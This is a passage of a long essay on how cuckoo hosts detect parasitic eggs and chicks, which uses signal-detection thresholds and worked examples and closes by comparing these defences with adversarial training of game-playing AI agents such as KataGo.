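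Experiments also show that *d* matters a great deal. *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* reports tests with eggs taken from other nests of the same species. Great reed warblers rejected 14% of these eggs when they looked natural and 93% when the researchers had painted them plain brown or blue. Reed warblers rejected 4% and 62%, respectively.

### What rejection costs a reed warbler

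Nicholas Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik worked out the payoffs for reed warblers in 1996, and Davies sets out the calculation. A normal nest holds four warbler eggs. A cuckoo removes one and lays its own, which leaves three. Warblers that try to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg choose wrongly 30% of the time, and the cuckoo chick then destroys the brood. When they choose correctly, they still break an average of half an egg of their own. The researchers assumed that warblers without a cuckoo egg would make mistakes just as often, losing 1.2 eggs each time. The average number of eggs left is therefore:

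| | No cuckoo egg | Cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 4 | 0 |
| Try to reject | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 ≈ 3.6 | 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 |

Trying to reject loses 0.4 eggs in a nest without a cuckoo and saves 1.75 in a nest with one. If cuckoos lay in a share *f* of nests, rejection pays when

1.75*f* > 0.4(1 − *f*), or *f* > 0.4 / 2.15 ≈ 19%.

Cuckoos laid in 22% of nests at the researchers' sites in 1985, in 9% the next year, and in about 6% across Britain. At these rates, most warblers should accept well-matched eggs. As expected, they kept 97% of well-matched model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs.

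The critical level of 19% depends heavily on the assumed rate of mistakes in nests without a cuckoo. If warblers made mistakes in only 10% of those nests, trying to reject would lose just 0.12 eggs there, and the critical level would fall to about 6%. Accepting would then be about as good as rejecting across Britain, instead of clearly better.

### Whether hosts adjust to the risk

Since the best threshold depends on *p*, a host should become stricter when it has reason to suspect a parasite. Reed warblers rejected 56% of well-matched model eggs after the researchers placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. If seeing a cuckoo always meant that it had laid an egg, all the warblers should have tried to reject one, but cuckoos sometimes visit a nest only to inspect it.

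Warblers also seem to adjust over longer periods. At Wicken Fen in England, the share of nests with cuckoo eggs fell from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected a badly matched model egg fell from 75% to 25%. Davies reports that the drop in rejection was probably too fast for genetic change, so individual birds must have been responding to the risk.

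A strange egg can also make a host stricter. Hauber, Moskát and Bán (2006) found in *Experimental shift in hosts' acceptance threshold of inaccurate-mimic brood parasite eggs* that great reed warblers usually accepted one of their own eggs with extra spots painted on it. But they rejected such an egg if they had recently rejected one whose background colour the researchers had completely covered.

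*Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar change in the grey bushchat, a cuckoo host in south-western China. Only one of 18 bushchats rejected a blue model egg, but six of 11 others that had already rejected a white finch egg rejected the blue one. Rejecting the white egg did not mark those 11 as unusually suspicious, because 14 of 15 bushchats in another test also rejected it. However, the 11 got the blue egg later in incubation, after more time to learn what their own eggs looked like, which may explain part of the difference.

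The evidence from real cuckoos is weaker. Štětková, Šulc and colleagues filmed great reed warbler nests in the Czech Republic and analysed 70 in which a cuckoo had laid (*Egg mimicry, not the sight of a common cuckoo, is the cue*). The warblers rejected the egg in 20 of 49 nests where they had seen the cuckoo laying, and in 6 of 21 where they had not. Seeing the cuckoo had no statistically significant effect on rejection after the researchers allowed for how well the cuckoo's egg matched the warblers' own.

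The study could have missed a substantial effect of seeing a cuckoo, because the confidence interval ran from less than half the odds of rejection to about five times the odds. Cuckoos also laid in about three-quarters of nests in this area, so seeing one gave the warblers much less new information than it would in most of Britain. But earlier experiments may have exaggerated the response, because experimenters often left a stuffed cuckoo by the nest for five minutes, whereas a real one usually stays for seconds.

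Reeve's predictions have held up fairly well across species. Scharf and colleagues, including Reeve, found 45 papers that tested them. About 80% of the results agreed with the predictions, 11% agreed in part and 9% disagreed. Studies that find no effect may be less likely to be published, so the true rate of agreement could be lower.

One of the failures especially relevant to exploitation involves paper wasps. Wasps whose nest contained a parasitic wasp should have become stricter towards intruders, but they made more acceptance errors and more rejection errors. Moving a threshold can't increase both, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Nestmates and strangers must have become harder to tell apart, and Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasites may manipulate the wasps' recognition system.

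### Hosts that reject brown eggs

The model assumes that a host becomes more suspicious of an egg the more it differs from the host's own, in any direction. Hanley, Grim and colleagues tested this in *Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration* (2017). They painted model eggs in many shades between blue-green and brown, the natural range for birds' eggs, and put one in each of 82 blackbird nests in the Czech Republic and 52 American robin nests in New York State.

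Their statistical model put the rejection rates at:

| Host | Eggs browner than its own | Eggs more blue-green than its own |
|---|---|---|
| Blackbird | 87% | 66% |
| American robin | 78% | 0.4% |

A robin would therefore accept a very blue egg but reject a brown one, even if both differed equally from its own. When the researchers used colours from green to purple, which real eggs don't have, colour did not predict either species' response.

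This mainly changes what *x* measures. A robin can still balance the two kinds of error if *x* is brownness instead of difference. The rule makes sense for robins because the cowbirds that parasitise them lay browner eggs. It is less clear why blackbirds should use it, since they could meet foreign eggs that are either browner or bluer than their own. In both species, a parasite could get past the rule by laying a bluer egg, without imitating the host's.

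The bias isn't universal. *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure‐Winged Magpies (Cyanopica cyanus) Across China* found that these magpies rejected red and blue model eggs about equally often, and it lists other species, such as barn swallows, that are more tolerant of brown or reddish eggs. A parasite needs to know which rule its host follows, or to have evolved alongside it. (Which other features hosts inspect also varies by species.)

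### Lag or equilibrium

Rejection errors can explain why a warbler keeps an egg very like its own, but some hosts keep eggs that look nothing like theirs. Dunnocks lay plain turquoise eggs and accept the cuckoo's pale brown, spotted ones. If such an egg had a *d* of 6, the formula would give a threshold of about 3.3 even at *p* = 0.05. With that threshold, a dunnock would reject fewer than one in a thousand of its own eggs and accept about three in a thousand of the cuckoo's. The risk of rejecting their own eggs therefore can't explain why acceptance would be worthwhile for dunnocks.

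One explanation is evolutionary lag: these hosts would do better to reject parasitic eggs but have not yet evolved to do so. Brown-headed cowbirds met many new hosts as they spread across North America over about two centuries, while people cleared the forests. Davies classes hosts as accepters if they reject under a quarter of badly matched eggs, and counts 53% of tested cowbird hosts as accepters, compared with 26% of cuckoo hosts.

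The best evidence for evolutionary lag comes from comparing the cowbirds' old hosts, which live in grassland and scrub, with their new hosts, which live in forest. The old hosts reject more eggs, and among them, the species that lose more young to cowbirds also reject more. The new hosts show no such pattern, as one would expect if their behaviour has not yet had time to evolve in response to these losses.

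The other explanation is that acceptance is an equilibrium, in which hosts could not do better by changing. In 1993, Fugo Takasu and colleagues modelled how this could happen. When no hosts reject cuckoo eggs, cuckoos multiply and rejection starts to benefit hosts. As rejection spreads, cuckoos decline, perhaps until they parasitise too few nests for rejection to be worthwhile. The host population can then settle at a mixture of accepters and rejecters.

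Rejection can also harm a host for reasons other than the host confusing two similar eggs. Some small birds can't lift or pierce a cowbird's thick-shelled egg, so they can only keep it or abandon the nest. A young bird that finds a foreign egg in its first clutch may learn to treat that kind of egg as its own.

A host may recognise a parasite's egg and still accept it. Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020), in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, describe filmed hosts that touched or pecked foreign eggs in ways they seldom treated their own, but then kept them. These birds probably recognised the eggs, and keeping them is the better choice if removal is too risky. This behaviour fits an evolutionary equilibrium better than a lag in the evolution of recognition, though hosts could also have evolved to recognise foreign eggs before evolving to reject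 them.

Davies concludes that some hosts are at an equilibrium and others show evolutionary lag. Reed warblers look close to an equilibrium, because they change their behaviour when the risk of parasitism changes. Lag is more plausible for many of the cowbird's new hosts. Dunnocks are harder to explain. Cuckoos parasitise them about as often as hosts that reject cuckoo eggs, so an explanation based on lag has to account for why selection has not led dunnocks to reject them too.

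### Rare enemies and unequal stakes

A rare parasite can remain successful for either of two reasons. When it is very rare, defence may do a host more harm than good. When it is slightly more common, defence may help on balance but spread slowly, because so few hosts benefit. If a parasite ruins one nest in 50, even a perfect defence with no drawbacks saves only 2% of broods.

Grim (2006) uses this argument in *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds* to explain why so few hosts reject parasitic chicks. Rejecting eggs makes parasitic chicks rarer. If cuckoos lay in 20% of nests and hosts throw out three-quarters of the cuckoo eggs, cuckoo chicks appear in only 5% of nests, and selection for recognising them is a quarter as strong. Grim therefore predicts that chick rejection should evolve mainly in hosts that can't reject the eggs, and finds that the known cases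 fit.

The cuckoo also has more at stake than its host, an asymmetry that Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called the life–dinner principle in 1979. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal, so selection acts more strongly on the rabbit's speed. Similarly, a cuckoo egg that fails to fool its host dies, but a warbler that raises a cuckoo may breed again. Every cuckoo also descends from an unbroken line of cuckoos that fooled their hosts, whereas many of a warbler's ancestors never encountered a cuckoo.

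Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, turned a related idea into a model in which mimicry isn't fixed. The host, its own young and the parasite can each put effort into making recognition easier or harder. In the equilibrium where all three make some effort, the chance that the host recognises its young correctly is

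*C* = *u*₁*G*₁ / (*u*₁*G*₁ + *u*₂*G*₂).

*G*₁ is what the host's young gain from correct recognition, and *G*₂ is what the parasite gains from a mistake. *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the chances that each finds itself in a nest with the other. Suppose that the parasite gains three times as much as a host chick and is always in such a nest, while only one host chick in ten is. Then

*C* = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 1 × 3) ≈ 3%.

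The host's own gain does not appear in the formula. A host with more to gain makes more effort, but its young then reduce theirs by the same amount. This cancellation depends on how the model assumes the drawbacks of effort grow as effort increases. If the young make no effort, the host's gain does affect the result. The model also leaves out that parents and young are related. It is therefore better support for the general point that a parasite with much to gain can keep recognition poor than for any particular number.

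A parasite doesn't need good mimicry if its host doesn't reject foreign eggs. Nahid and colleagues (2025), writing for the ornithological society BOU, describe Asian koels in Bangladesh that lay spotted eggs among the plain blue eggs of common mynas, which rarely reject them. The koels laid just as often in dummy nests with quail eggs if mynas were nesting nearby. A small *d* often results from earlier host defences.

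### Punishment for rejecting

A parasite could also make acceptance worthwhile by punishing hosts that reject it. Amotz Zahavi proposed this in 1979, and biologists call it the mafia hypothesis. In Spain, great spotted cuckoos destroy the clutches of magpies that have removed a cuckoo egg. Ruiz-Raya and Soler report that magpies accept more cuckoo eggs after losing a clutch this way, and that prothonotary warblers respond to brown-headed cowbirds in a similar way.

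Acceptance can pay under this threat only if the host raises some of its own young alongside the parasite. Suppose that a magpie pair raises four young if it rejects safely, one if it accepts, and none if a cuckoo destroys the nest. If a share *m* of cuckoos retaliate, acceptance is better when

1 > 4(1 − *m*), or *m* > 75%.

A reed warbler that accepts a common cuckoo raises no young of its own, so retaliation could not make acceptance worthwhile. Magpies can lay again after losing a clutch, which increases the benefit of rejecting and makes the threat of retaliation less effective than in this example.

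Retaliation takes effort, because the cuckoo has to return and check the nest. Maria Abou Chakra and colleagues modelled the consequences in 2014 and found that host and cuckoo behaviour can cycle. If all hosts accept, cuckoos gain nothing by returning, so those that never retaliate do better. Once retaliation is rare, hosts do better to reject at first and accept only after losing a nest. Retaliation then benefits cuckoos again, because it makes these hosts accept next time. As retaliation spreads, hosts do better to accept from the start. The cycle requires hosts that learn and parasites that revisit nests.

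It is unclear how common such punishment is. In 22 years of records on dark-eyed juncos, another cowbird host, researchers found no sign that cowbirds retaliated against egg removal. Parasites may also destroy nests because a host that nests again gives them another chance to lay at the right time.

Retaliation reduces *A* in the threshold formula, because *A* measures how much worse it is for the host to accept a parasite than to reject one. If retaliation lowers *A* from 4 to 1 in the first example, the best threshold rises from 1.78 to 2.47, and the host should accept 68% of parasites instead of 41%.

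### When an attacker chooses the odds

The same reasoning applies to any agent that judges others by imperfect cues. *The action component of recognition systems* (Liebert and Starks, 2004) extends acceptance thresholds from kin to recognition in general. An agent that never accepts a fake is probably rejecting too many honest partners. Making it more or less suspicious reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better cue, which in the model means a larger *d*.

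But the formula treats *d* and *p* as fixed, and an attacker can change both. For example, *t* = 1.78 is the host's best threshold when *d* = 2 and *p* = 0.05. If the parasite improves its mimicry to *d* = 0.5 and the host keeps this threshold, the host accepts 90% of parasitic eggs. Its average loss rises from 0.12 to 0.22, which is worse than the 0.20 it would lose by accepting every egg, because it still throws out 4% of its own.

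The attacker can also raise *p*. The cyclic attacker does this by trying to create a ring of stones in every game against KataGo. If every egg the host met were parasitic, its average loss at *t* = 1.78 would be 0.41 × 4 ≈ 1.65, about 14 times its loss when the threshold was right.

A flexible threshold helps against this, as long as the agent can estimate *p* from what it sees. But an attacker could exploit that flexibility by planting a few obvious fakes to persuade the host that *p* is 0.3 when it is still 0.05. The host would then lower its threshold to 0.73 and throw out 23% of its own eggs, for an average loss of 0.24, which is again worse than accepting everything. This would suit an attacker that gains from the host's rejection errors, such as a seller who wants a buyer to distrust its honest rivals.

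An agent that can't trust any estimate of *p* could instead choose the minimax threshold, which limits its loss whatever *p* turns out to be. This requires the two errors to do equal harm when they are possible:

*R* · [1 − Φ(*t*)] = *A* · Φ(*t* − *d*).

With *d* = 2, *A* = 4 and *R* = 1, the solution is *t* ≈ 0.55. The host then loses an average of 0.29 per egg, however common parasites are. That is far less than 1.65, but while parasites remain at 5% it is more than twice the 0.12 that the host could achieve, mostly because the host throws out 29% of its own eggs. This threshold protects the host only against changes in *p*. If the parasite can bring *d* close to zero, no threshold will separate the eggs.

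## How hosts tell their own young from a parasite's

Moving an acceptance threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so a host needs better information to make fewer of both. It can get that information when a cuckoo approaches the nest, when a foreign egg appears, and after the chick hatches. *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites* (Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore, 2014) describes host defences at each of these stages, and parasites that get past them.

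### Mobbing

Many small birds mob a cuckoo that comes near their nest, calling at it and sometimes attacking it. A host that drives the cuckoo away avoids nearly all the harm, and *Uncovering Dangerous Cheats* describes later defences as less beneficial than earlier ones. But the host has to recognise the cuckoo, and a grey common cuckoo looks like a sparrowhawk, which hunts reed warblers. A warbler that attacks without looking carefully may be attacking a predator.

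Reed warblers learn whom to mob partly by watching their neighbours. Davies and Welbergen, in *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, report that warblers mobbed cuckoos more after seeing neighbours do so. Seeing neighbours mob a harmless parrot did not change how they treated parrots or cuckoos, so warblers don't simply copy any attack they see. Langmore (2012) points out that the warblers may already have recognised cuckoos and mobbed harder because the risk seemed higher.

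A later experiment makes learning more likely. Some female common cuckoos are reddish-brown instead of grey. Rose Thorogood and Nicholas Davies put models of both kinds at neighbouring nests. The University of Cambridge reported in 2012 that warblers then mobbed more only when the model was the colour their neighbours had mobbed. If they had only become more wary in general, they should have mobbed both colours more.

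Such specific learning gives the rarer colour an advantage. Suppose that each pair of warblers has watched three neighbours mob one cuckoo each, and that 10% of cuckoos are reddish-brown. The chance that a pair has seen its neighbours mob a reddish-brown cuckoo is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%,

while the chance that it has seen them mob a grey one is 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%. If reddish-brown cuckoos became more common, more warblers would learn to mob them, and the advantage would disappear once the two colours were equally common.

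The hawk disguise does not work on every host. Trnka and Grim (2013), in *Color plumage polymorphism and predator mimicry in brood parasites*, found that it gave cuckoos little protection against great reed warblers, which defend their nests aggressively. Other parasites rely little on disguise. Mockingbirds attack most shiny cowbirds that come to lay, often brutally, but the cowbirds endure the attacks until they have laid.

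Hosts also mob less when cuckoos are rare. At Wicken Fen, where reed warblers came to reject fewer eggs as cuckoos declined, the share of pairs that mobbed a model cuckoo also fell, from 90% to 38% (Thorogood and Davies, 2013, *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses to Track Three Decades*). The warblers' response to other nest enemies did not change, so they had not become less aggressive in general.

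### Finding the foreign egg

A host can look for a foreign egg by comparing each egg with a template of its own eggs, as the threshold model assumes, or by picking out the egg that differs from the rest of the clutch.

Picking the odd one out requires no memory, but it fails if most of the eggs are foreign. If a nest holds two cuckoo finch eggs and one of the host's, the host's egg is the odd one. A template still works there, but only if the bird has learned it correctly. Feeney and colleagues report that great reed warblers and tawny-flanked prinias, an African host of the cuckoo finch, use both methods, which presumably offsets some of the weaknesses of each.

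Hosts may also judge an egg by several features, including its colour, pattern, size and shape. Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens showed in 2010 that prinias use multiple visual cues when they reject eggs. A prinia may therefore reject a parasite's egg that matches its own eggs in colour but not in pattern.

Parasites have responded mainly by laying eggs that look more like the host's. In one large collection spanning 40 years, the eggs of prinias and their parasite, the cuckoo finch, both changed quickly in appearance, and the cuckoo finch's eggs closely tracked the prinias'. Several bronze-cuckoos, small relatives of the common cuckoo, instead lay dark eggs in domed nests, which are so dim that the hosts may not see them.

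### Eggs with a signature

A host can also make its own eggs easier to recognise. *Can explainable AI classify shrike (Laniidae) eggs by uncovering species-wide pigmentation patterns?* lists three properties of a good egg signature. A female's eggs should look alike, differ from other females' eggs, and have a pattern that is hard to copy.

Differences between females' eggs help hosts because a parasite can't adjust its egg to each nest. If the females of a host species lay ten equally common types of egg, a parasite that copies one type perfectly and chooses nests at random will match the host's eggs in only 10% of nests.

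Mary Caswell Stoddard, Rebecca Kilner and Christopher Town studied these signatures on the eggs of cuckoo hosts using pattern-matching software, which Smithsonian Magazine's *Software Used for Facial Recognition Teases Out Secret Messages* compares to facial recognition. *Birds evolve 'signature' patterns to distinguish cuckoo eggs from their own* (2014) reports that some species used two of three signature strategies but none used all three. Kilner suggested that a signature with all three would be too complex for the host to recognise easily.

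Another possibility is that a host with one good defence gains little by adding more. *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* (Spottiswoode and Stevens, 2011) compared three hosts of the cuckoo finch and found that the more varied a species' eggs were, the less precise it was at telling eggs apart. If most foreign eggs look very different from a female's own, a crude check will catch them.

Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, likewise found that hosts tend to improve one property or the other. Both explanations fit this result. Dixit (2023), in *Repeatable randomness invariant properties and the design of biological signatures*, notes that complexity makes a signature harder to forge but may also have drawbacks.

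### Why parents accept a strange chick

Many hosts that can spot a slightly odd egg still feed a chick that looks nothing like their own. In 1993 Arnon Lotem proposed that learning to recognise chicks could do these hosts more harm than good.

A bird that learns what its eggs look like from its first clutch usually sees some of its own, even if the clutch includes a cuckoo's egg. At worst it learns to accept both kinds. But a common cuckoo chick throws everything else out of the nest, so if a cuckoo lays in a pair's first nest, the cuckoo is the only chick the pair sees. Parents that learned what their young look like from this chick would reject their own in every later year.

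A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that cuckoos lay in a share *f* of nests and that each pair breeds once a year. A pair that accepts every chick raises its own brood in a share 1 − *f* of years. A pair that learns from its first brood has a chance *f* of learning the wrong chick, after which it raises no young of its own. If it learns the right one, it can desert any later cuckoo chick and nest again, which is worth *s* normal broods. In each later year, the learner raises an average of

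(1 − *f*) × [(1 − *f*) + *f* · *s*]

broods. This is more than 1 − *f* only if the part in square brackets is more than 1, which requires *s* > 1. By the time the pair deserts a cuckoo chick, its first brood is dead and much of the season may be over, so a second attempt is unlikely to be worth more than a normal brood. Learning is then worse than accepting every chick, however common cuckoos are. With *f* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.3, for example, the learner raises about 0.69 broods a year and the accepter 0.80.

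The argument depends on the cuckoo being alone in the nest. Parents that raise a cowbird alongside their own chicks would see both, so they would not learn to reject their own. The argument also doesn't apply to a host that recognises its young without having to learn. Grim doubts that any earlier explanation accounts for the rarity of chick rejection in general, and prefers the explanation that parasitic chicks are themselves rare. One reason Grim gives is that nearly all groups of birds have abilities that could help them recognise a parasitic chick but don't use them this way.

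### Fairy-wrens and the taught call

The superb fairy-wren, a small Australian bird, does reject cuckoo chicks. In 2003 Naomi Langmore and colleagues reported that fairy-wrens abandoned about 40% of nests in which a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo was the only chick. The main cue was that the chick was alone, which the parents can notice without learning what their own young look like. This somewhat supports Lotem's argument, because the wrens avoid the mistake it describes.

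But a wren's own brood may have only one chick, so the rule can go wrong. Fairy-wrens make fewer mistakes by also responding to how the chick looks and sounds, and to how high the risk of cuckoos seems.

A chick's call may identify its family. *Embryonic learning of vocal passwords in superb fairy-wrens reveals intruder cuckoo nestlings* (Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues, 2012) found that female fairy-wrens call to their eggs, and that their chicks later beg with a call containing a key part of the mother's. *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* (Yong, 2012) describes the mother's call as a two-second trill, given about once every four minutes during the last week or so before hatching.

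The researchers swapped eggs between nests to find out whether chicks learn the call. The chicks' calls were most like those of their foster mothers, less like those of their genetic mothers, and least like those of cuckoo chicks. The parents also responded more to recordings of chicks that had hatched in their own nest than to recordings of cuckoos or wrens from other nests.

A cuckoo embryo seems to have too little time to learn the call. Scientific American's *Wrens Teach Eggs to Sing* reports that wren embryos hear it for about five days, but cuckoo embryos hatch earlier and hear it for only about two.

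Further work supports the idea that embryos learn. In *Nestling Begging Calls Resemble Maternal Vocal Signatures When Mothers Call Slowly*, Kleindorfer, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) recorded 125 females of eight related species and found that mothers of every species called in the nest. The heart rates of superb fairy-wren embryos changed more in response to the signature part of the call than to another part. Across the eight species, mothers that called more slowly had chicks whose calls were more like their own.

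How much the call protects wrens from cuckoos is less clear. Few cuckoos laid in the nests that Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues studied, so the evidence that parents use the call comes mostly from recordings. Newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos sound much like young wrens, as ten Cate notes, though they could lack the note that identifies a particular family. According to Scientific American, Sonia Kleindorfer, who led the work, says there is evidence that these chicks try different calls to guess the right one.

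The calling may also have another purpose. Kleindorfer and colleagues mention that parents of a related species, the red-backed fairy-wren, give more food to chicks that copy the call accurately, so mothers might have started calling for reasons unrelated to cuckoos.

Researchers also disagree about whether the mothers are teaching. By the usual definition, teaching must put the teacher at some disadvantage. *The cost of teaching embryos in superb fairy-wrens* (2014) found that predation at artificial nests was five times as high when researchers played 15 calls an hour as when they played none, and eight times as high when they played 30. At natural nests, mothers whose eggs were taken by predators had called an average of 18.3 times an hour, compared with 11.4 for mothers whose nests survived.

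A 2017 commentary objected that losing eggs is neither an immediate nor a personal cost to the mother. The researchers' reply, *Teaching behavior is responsive and costly in fairy-wrens* (2018), agreed that the cost needs more study. This dispute is about the definition of teaching, so the call could still help parents recognise their young even if the critics are right.

### Gerygones that throw out cuckoo chicks

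A fairy-wren that abandons a cuckoo chick has already lost its own brood. Gerygones, small songbirds of Australia and nearby islands, sometimes throw the cuckoo chick out of the nest within hours of its hatching. They can save some of their own eggs or chicks if they do this before the cuckoo pushes them out.

Attisano (2026), in *Application*, summarises several studies of the fan-tailed gerygone in New Caledonia. These birds usually remove a shining bronze-cuckoo chick within a day, and the researchers never saw them remove their own young by mistake. But the birds don't remove the cuckoo's eggs, even though these are about 20% larger than their own and a different colour.

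To find out why gerygones don't remove cuckoo eggs, researchers put artificial eggs in their nests. The birds removed undersized eggs of every colour but never removed eggs as large as real ones. Attisano concludes that gerygones recognise cuckoo eggs but can't grasp them. The experiment is good evidence that full-sized eggs are too big to remove, but weaker evidence that the birds recognise a cuckoo's egg by its colour, since they also removed small eggs coloured like their own.

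Other experiments tested how gerygones recognise chicks. Parents were more likely to remove a chick brought from another nest if it had no down feathers or if it was introduced before the first of their own chicks had hatched. The colour of artificial chicks made no difference, but parents removed artificial chicks less often than real ones, perhaps because the artificial chicks lacked something the parents look for. Gerygone and cuckoo chicks also have different begging calls, which parents could use to tell them apart.

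### Cuckoo chicks that look like their hosts' young

Rejection by hosts has led some cuckoo chicks to evolve a close resemblance to the hosts' own young. In *Coevolution with hosts underpins speciation in brood-parasitic cuckoos*, Langmore, Grealy and colleagues combined two decades of fieldwork with DNA from museum specimens, including eggshells. They found that where one species of bronze-cuckoo uses several hosts, it has split into genetic lineages, each with chicks that resemble the young of its particular host.

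Scientific American's *Cuckoo Chicks Are Sleeper Agents in Evolutionary Arms Race* reports that little bronze-cuckoos in northern Queensland parasitize two species of gerygone that live in the same area. The cuckoos there belong to two subspecies, each with chicks that match those of its own host, so distance alone can't explain the division.

Matching the host's chicks is harder for the cuckoo in New Caledonia because gerygone chicks there can be bright or dark, and both kinds may share a nest. Most cuckoo chicks there are bright, but Attisano found that, as birds see them, they resemble both kinds of gerygone chick in some ways. This may help a cuckoo that can't predict which kind of brood it will hatch into, though the gerygones still reject it.

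Cuckoo chicks also match their hosts' calls, and the match is closer in places where hosts don't reject chicks. Those hosts may be unable to tell cuckoo chicks from their own because the imitation has become so good. So a host that never rejects a cuckoo chick may still have evolved a defence.

### Rejecting eggs or chicks, but not both

Dillenseger (2024), in the review *Active defence mechanisms in brood parasitism hosts and their consequences*, concluded that a host species seems to reject either parasites' eggs or their chicks, but not both. Science in Poland describes the same pattern, in which many hosts in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas remove foreign eggs but feed any chick that hatches, while hosts of the shining bronze-cuckoo leave the eggs alone.

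Grim's explanation predicts this pattern, and the gerygone fits because it can't remove the eggs. But the pattern may look stricter than it is, since good mimicry could make rejection at one stage too rare for researchers to notice. Some hosts also seem to reject at neither stage. The yellow-rumped thornbill evicts neither eggs nor chicks, but Medina and Langmore, in *Batten down the thatches*, found that it has defences against the adult cuckoo.

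The stage at which hosts reject a parasite, egg or chick, can also affect whether the parasite splits into new species. A female cuckoo's daughters can inherit her egg pattern whoever their father is. But sons and daughters both need to look like the host's chicks, so Dillenseger expects the genes for that resemblance to come from both parents. A female that mated with a male from another host's lineage might have chicks that match neither host. Selection should therefore favour cuckoos that mate within their own lineage, which could eventually lead to separate species.

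### Limits that need no recognition

Some hosts can stop caring for a parasite without recognising it. Tomáš Grim found in 2007 that reed warblers sometimes abandon a chick that stays in the nest much longer than their own young would. Parents that follow such a time limit don't need to know what a cuckoo looks like, so they can't mistakenly learn to treat a cuckoo chick as their own. Reed warblers also reject eggs, so they are an exception to Dillenseger's rule if this desertion counts as rejecting a chick.

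Hosts can also reduce the harm a parasite does without rejecting it. Great spotted cuckoos usually damage some of a magpie's eggs when they lay, and magpies have evolved to lay large clutches, which make up for part of the loss. Hosts with a long history of brown-headed cowbirds instead lay smaller clutches and nest more often than newer hosts, so they lose less when a cowbird ruins one nest.

### What makes a defence hard to beat

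Using more features helps a host because small differences add up. If the features vary independently and the host weighs them well, the overall difference between its eggs and the parasite's, measured as in the threshold model, is

*d* = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + …).

Four features that each give a difference of 1 give a combined difference of √4 = 2. In the earlier example, where one egg in 20 was a cuckoo's, a host would do best to accept about 85% of parasitic eggs if it used one such feature and 41% if it used all four. The gain is smaller if the features tend to occur together, because a parasite that copies one will often have copied the others.

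An individual secret, such as an egg pattern or a family's call, prevents a parasite from succeeding everywhere with one disguise. It works better when the parasite gets only one guess. A cuckoo finch can't change its egg after laying it, but a cuckoo chick can try a new call whenever a parent arrives, and food tells it when a call has worked. If each try has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is

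1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

A parent that deserts early leaves the chick fewer tries, but also has less time to be sure that the chick isn't its own.

Defences at several stages can stop far more parasites than any one of them. If mobbing stops 30% of cuckoos, egg rejection stops 40% of the rest and chick rejection stops 40% of those that remain, then

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

get through. The stages help most when each requires a different disguise, as a hawk-like adult, a matching egg and a matching chick do. But each stage also leaves less for the next one to do. In this example, chick rejection stops only 17% of all the cuckoos that approach, compared with 40% if it were the host's only defence.

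A limit that doesn't depend on recognition is hardest to beat when a parasite would have to give up much of its advantage to stay within the limit. A cuckoo would have to leave the nest sooner, and probably smaller, to stay within a warbler's time limit. It would have to let a fairy-wren's young live, and share food with them, to avoid being the lone chick in the nest. Common cuckoos, at least, grow and survive less well when they share a nest. But a time limit can also harm the host's own young if bad weather or a food shortage slows their growth, so parents have to allow some extra time, which a parasite can also use.

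## Defending learned policies against agents that adapt

Host birds need many generations to evolve a new defence, but a developer who discovers an attack on a robot or a Go program can start retraining the system the same day. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the system is trained against attacks until it can withstand them. This nearly always stops the attack used in training, but is much less likely to stop an attacker that also keeps learning.

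### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues further trained the simulated runner that fell over when it faced a contorted blocker, using that same blocker as its opponent. The blocker's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%. But the runner faced no other opponent during this training, and it lost its ability to play against ordinary blockers.

In another version, the researchers chose at random before each game whether the runner would face the attacker or an ordinary blocker. This runner resisted the attacker about as well and forgot much less. An ordinary blocker won 57% of games against it, compared with 48% before. The runner therefore gained about 77 percentage points against the attacker and lost 9 against the ordinary blocker, so the retraining is worthwhile if attackers make up more than

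9 / (9 + 77) ≈ 10%

of its opponents. Blinding the runner, which also defeats this attacker, is worthwhile only above 27%.

The researchers then froze the retrained runners and trained a new attacker against each. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one, and they also beat the original runner. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first attacker never touched it. Gleave and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, because it suggests the retrained runner no longer falls over from confusion alone. But they describe only one new attacker for each runner, and another might have found a different way to confuse it.

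### What KataGo learned from practising on rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions that contained the rings of stones used in the cyclic attack. They later added more positions that online players had found. The resulting networks never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the defended KataGo, and its win rate rose from zero back up to 92%. The attacker's extra training used only 8% as much computation as the defensive training, and its strategy hardly changed.

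More training of the same kind did not solve the problem. An earlier retrained attacker had won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 network when the network examined 4,096 positions per move. By the end of the year, the network had trained on rings more than twice as much, but a newly retrained attacker won 65% of games against it when it searched the same number of positions.

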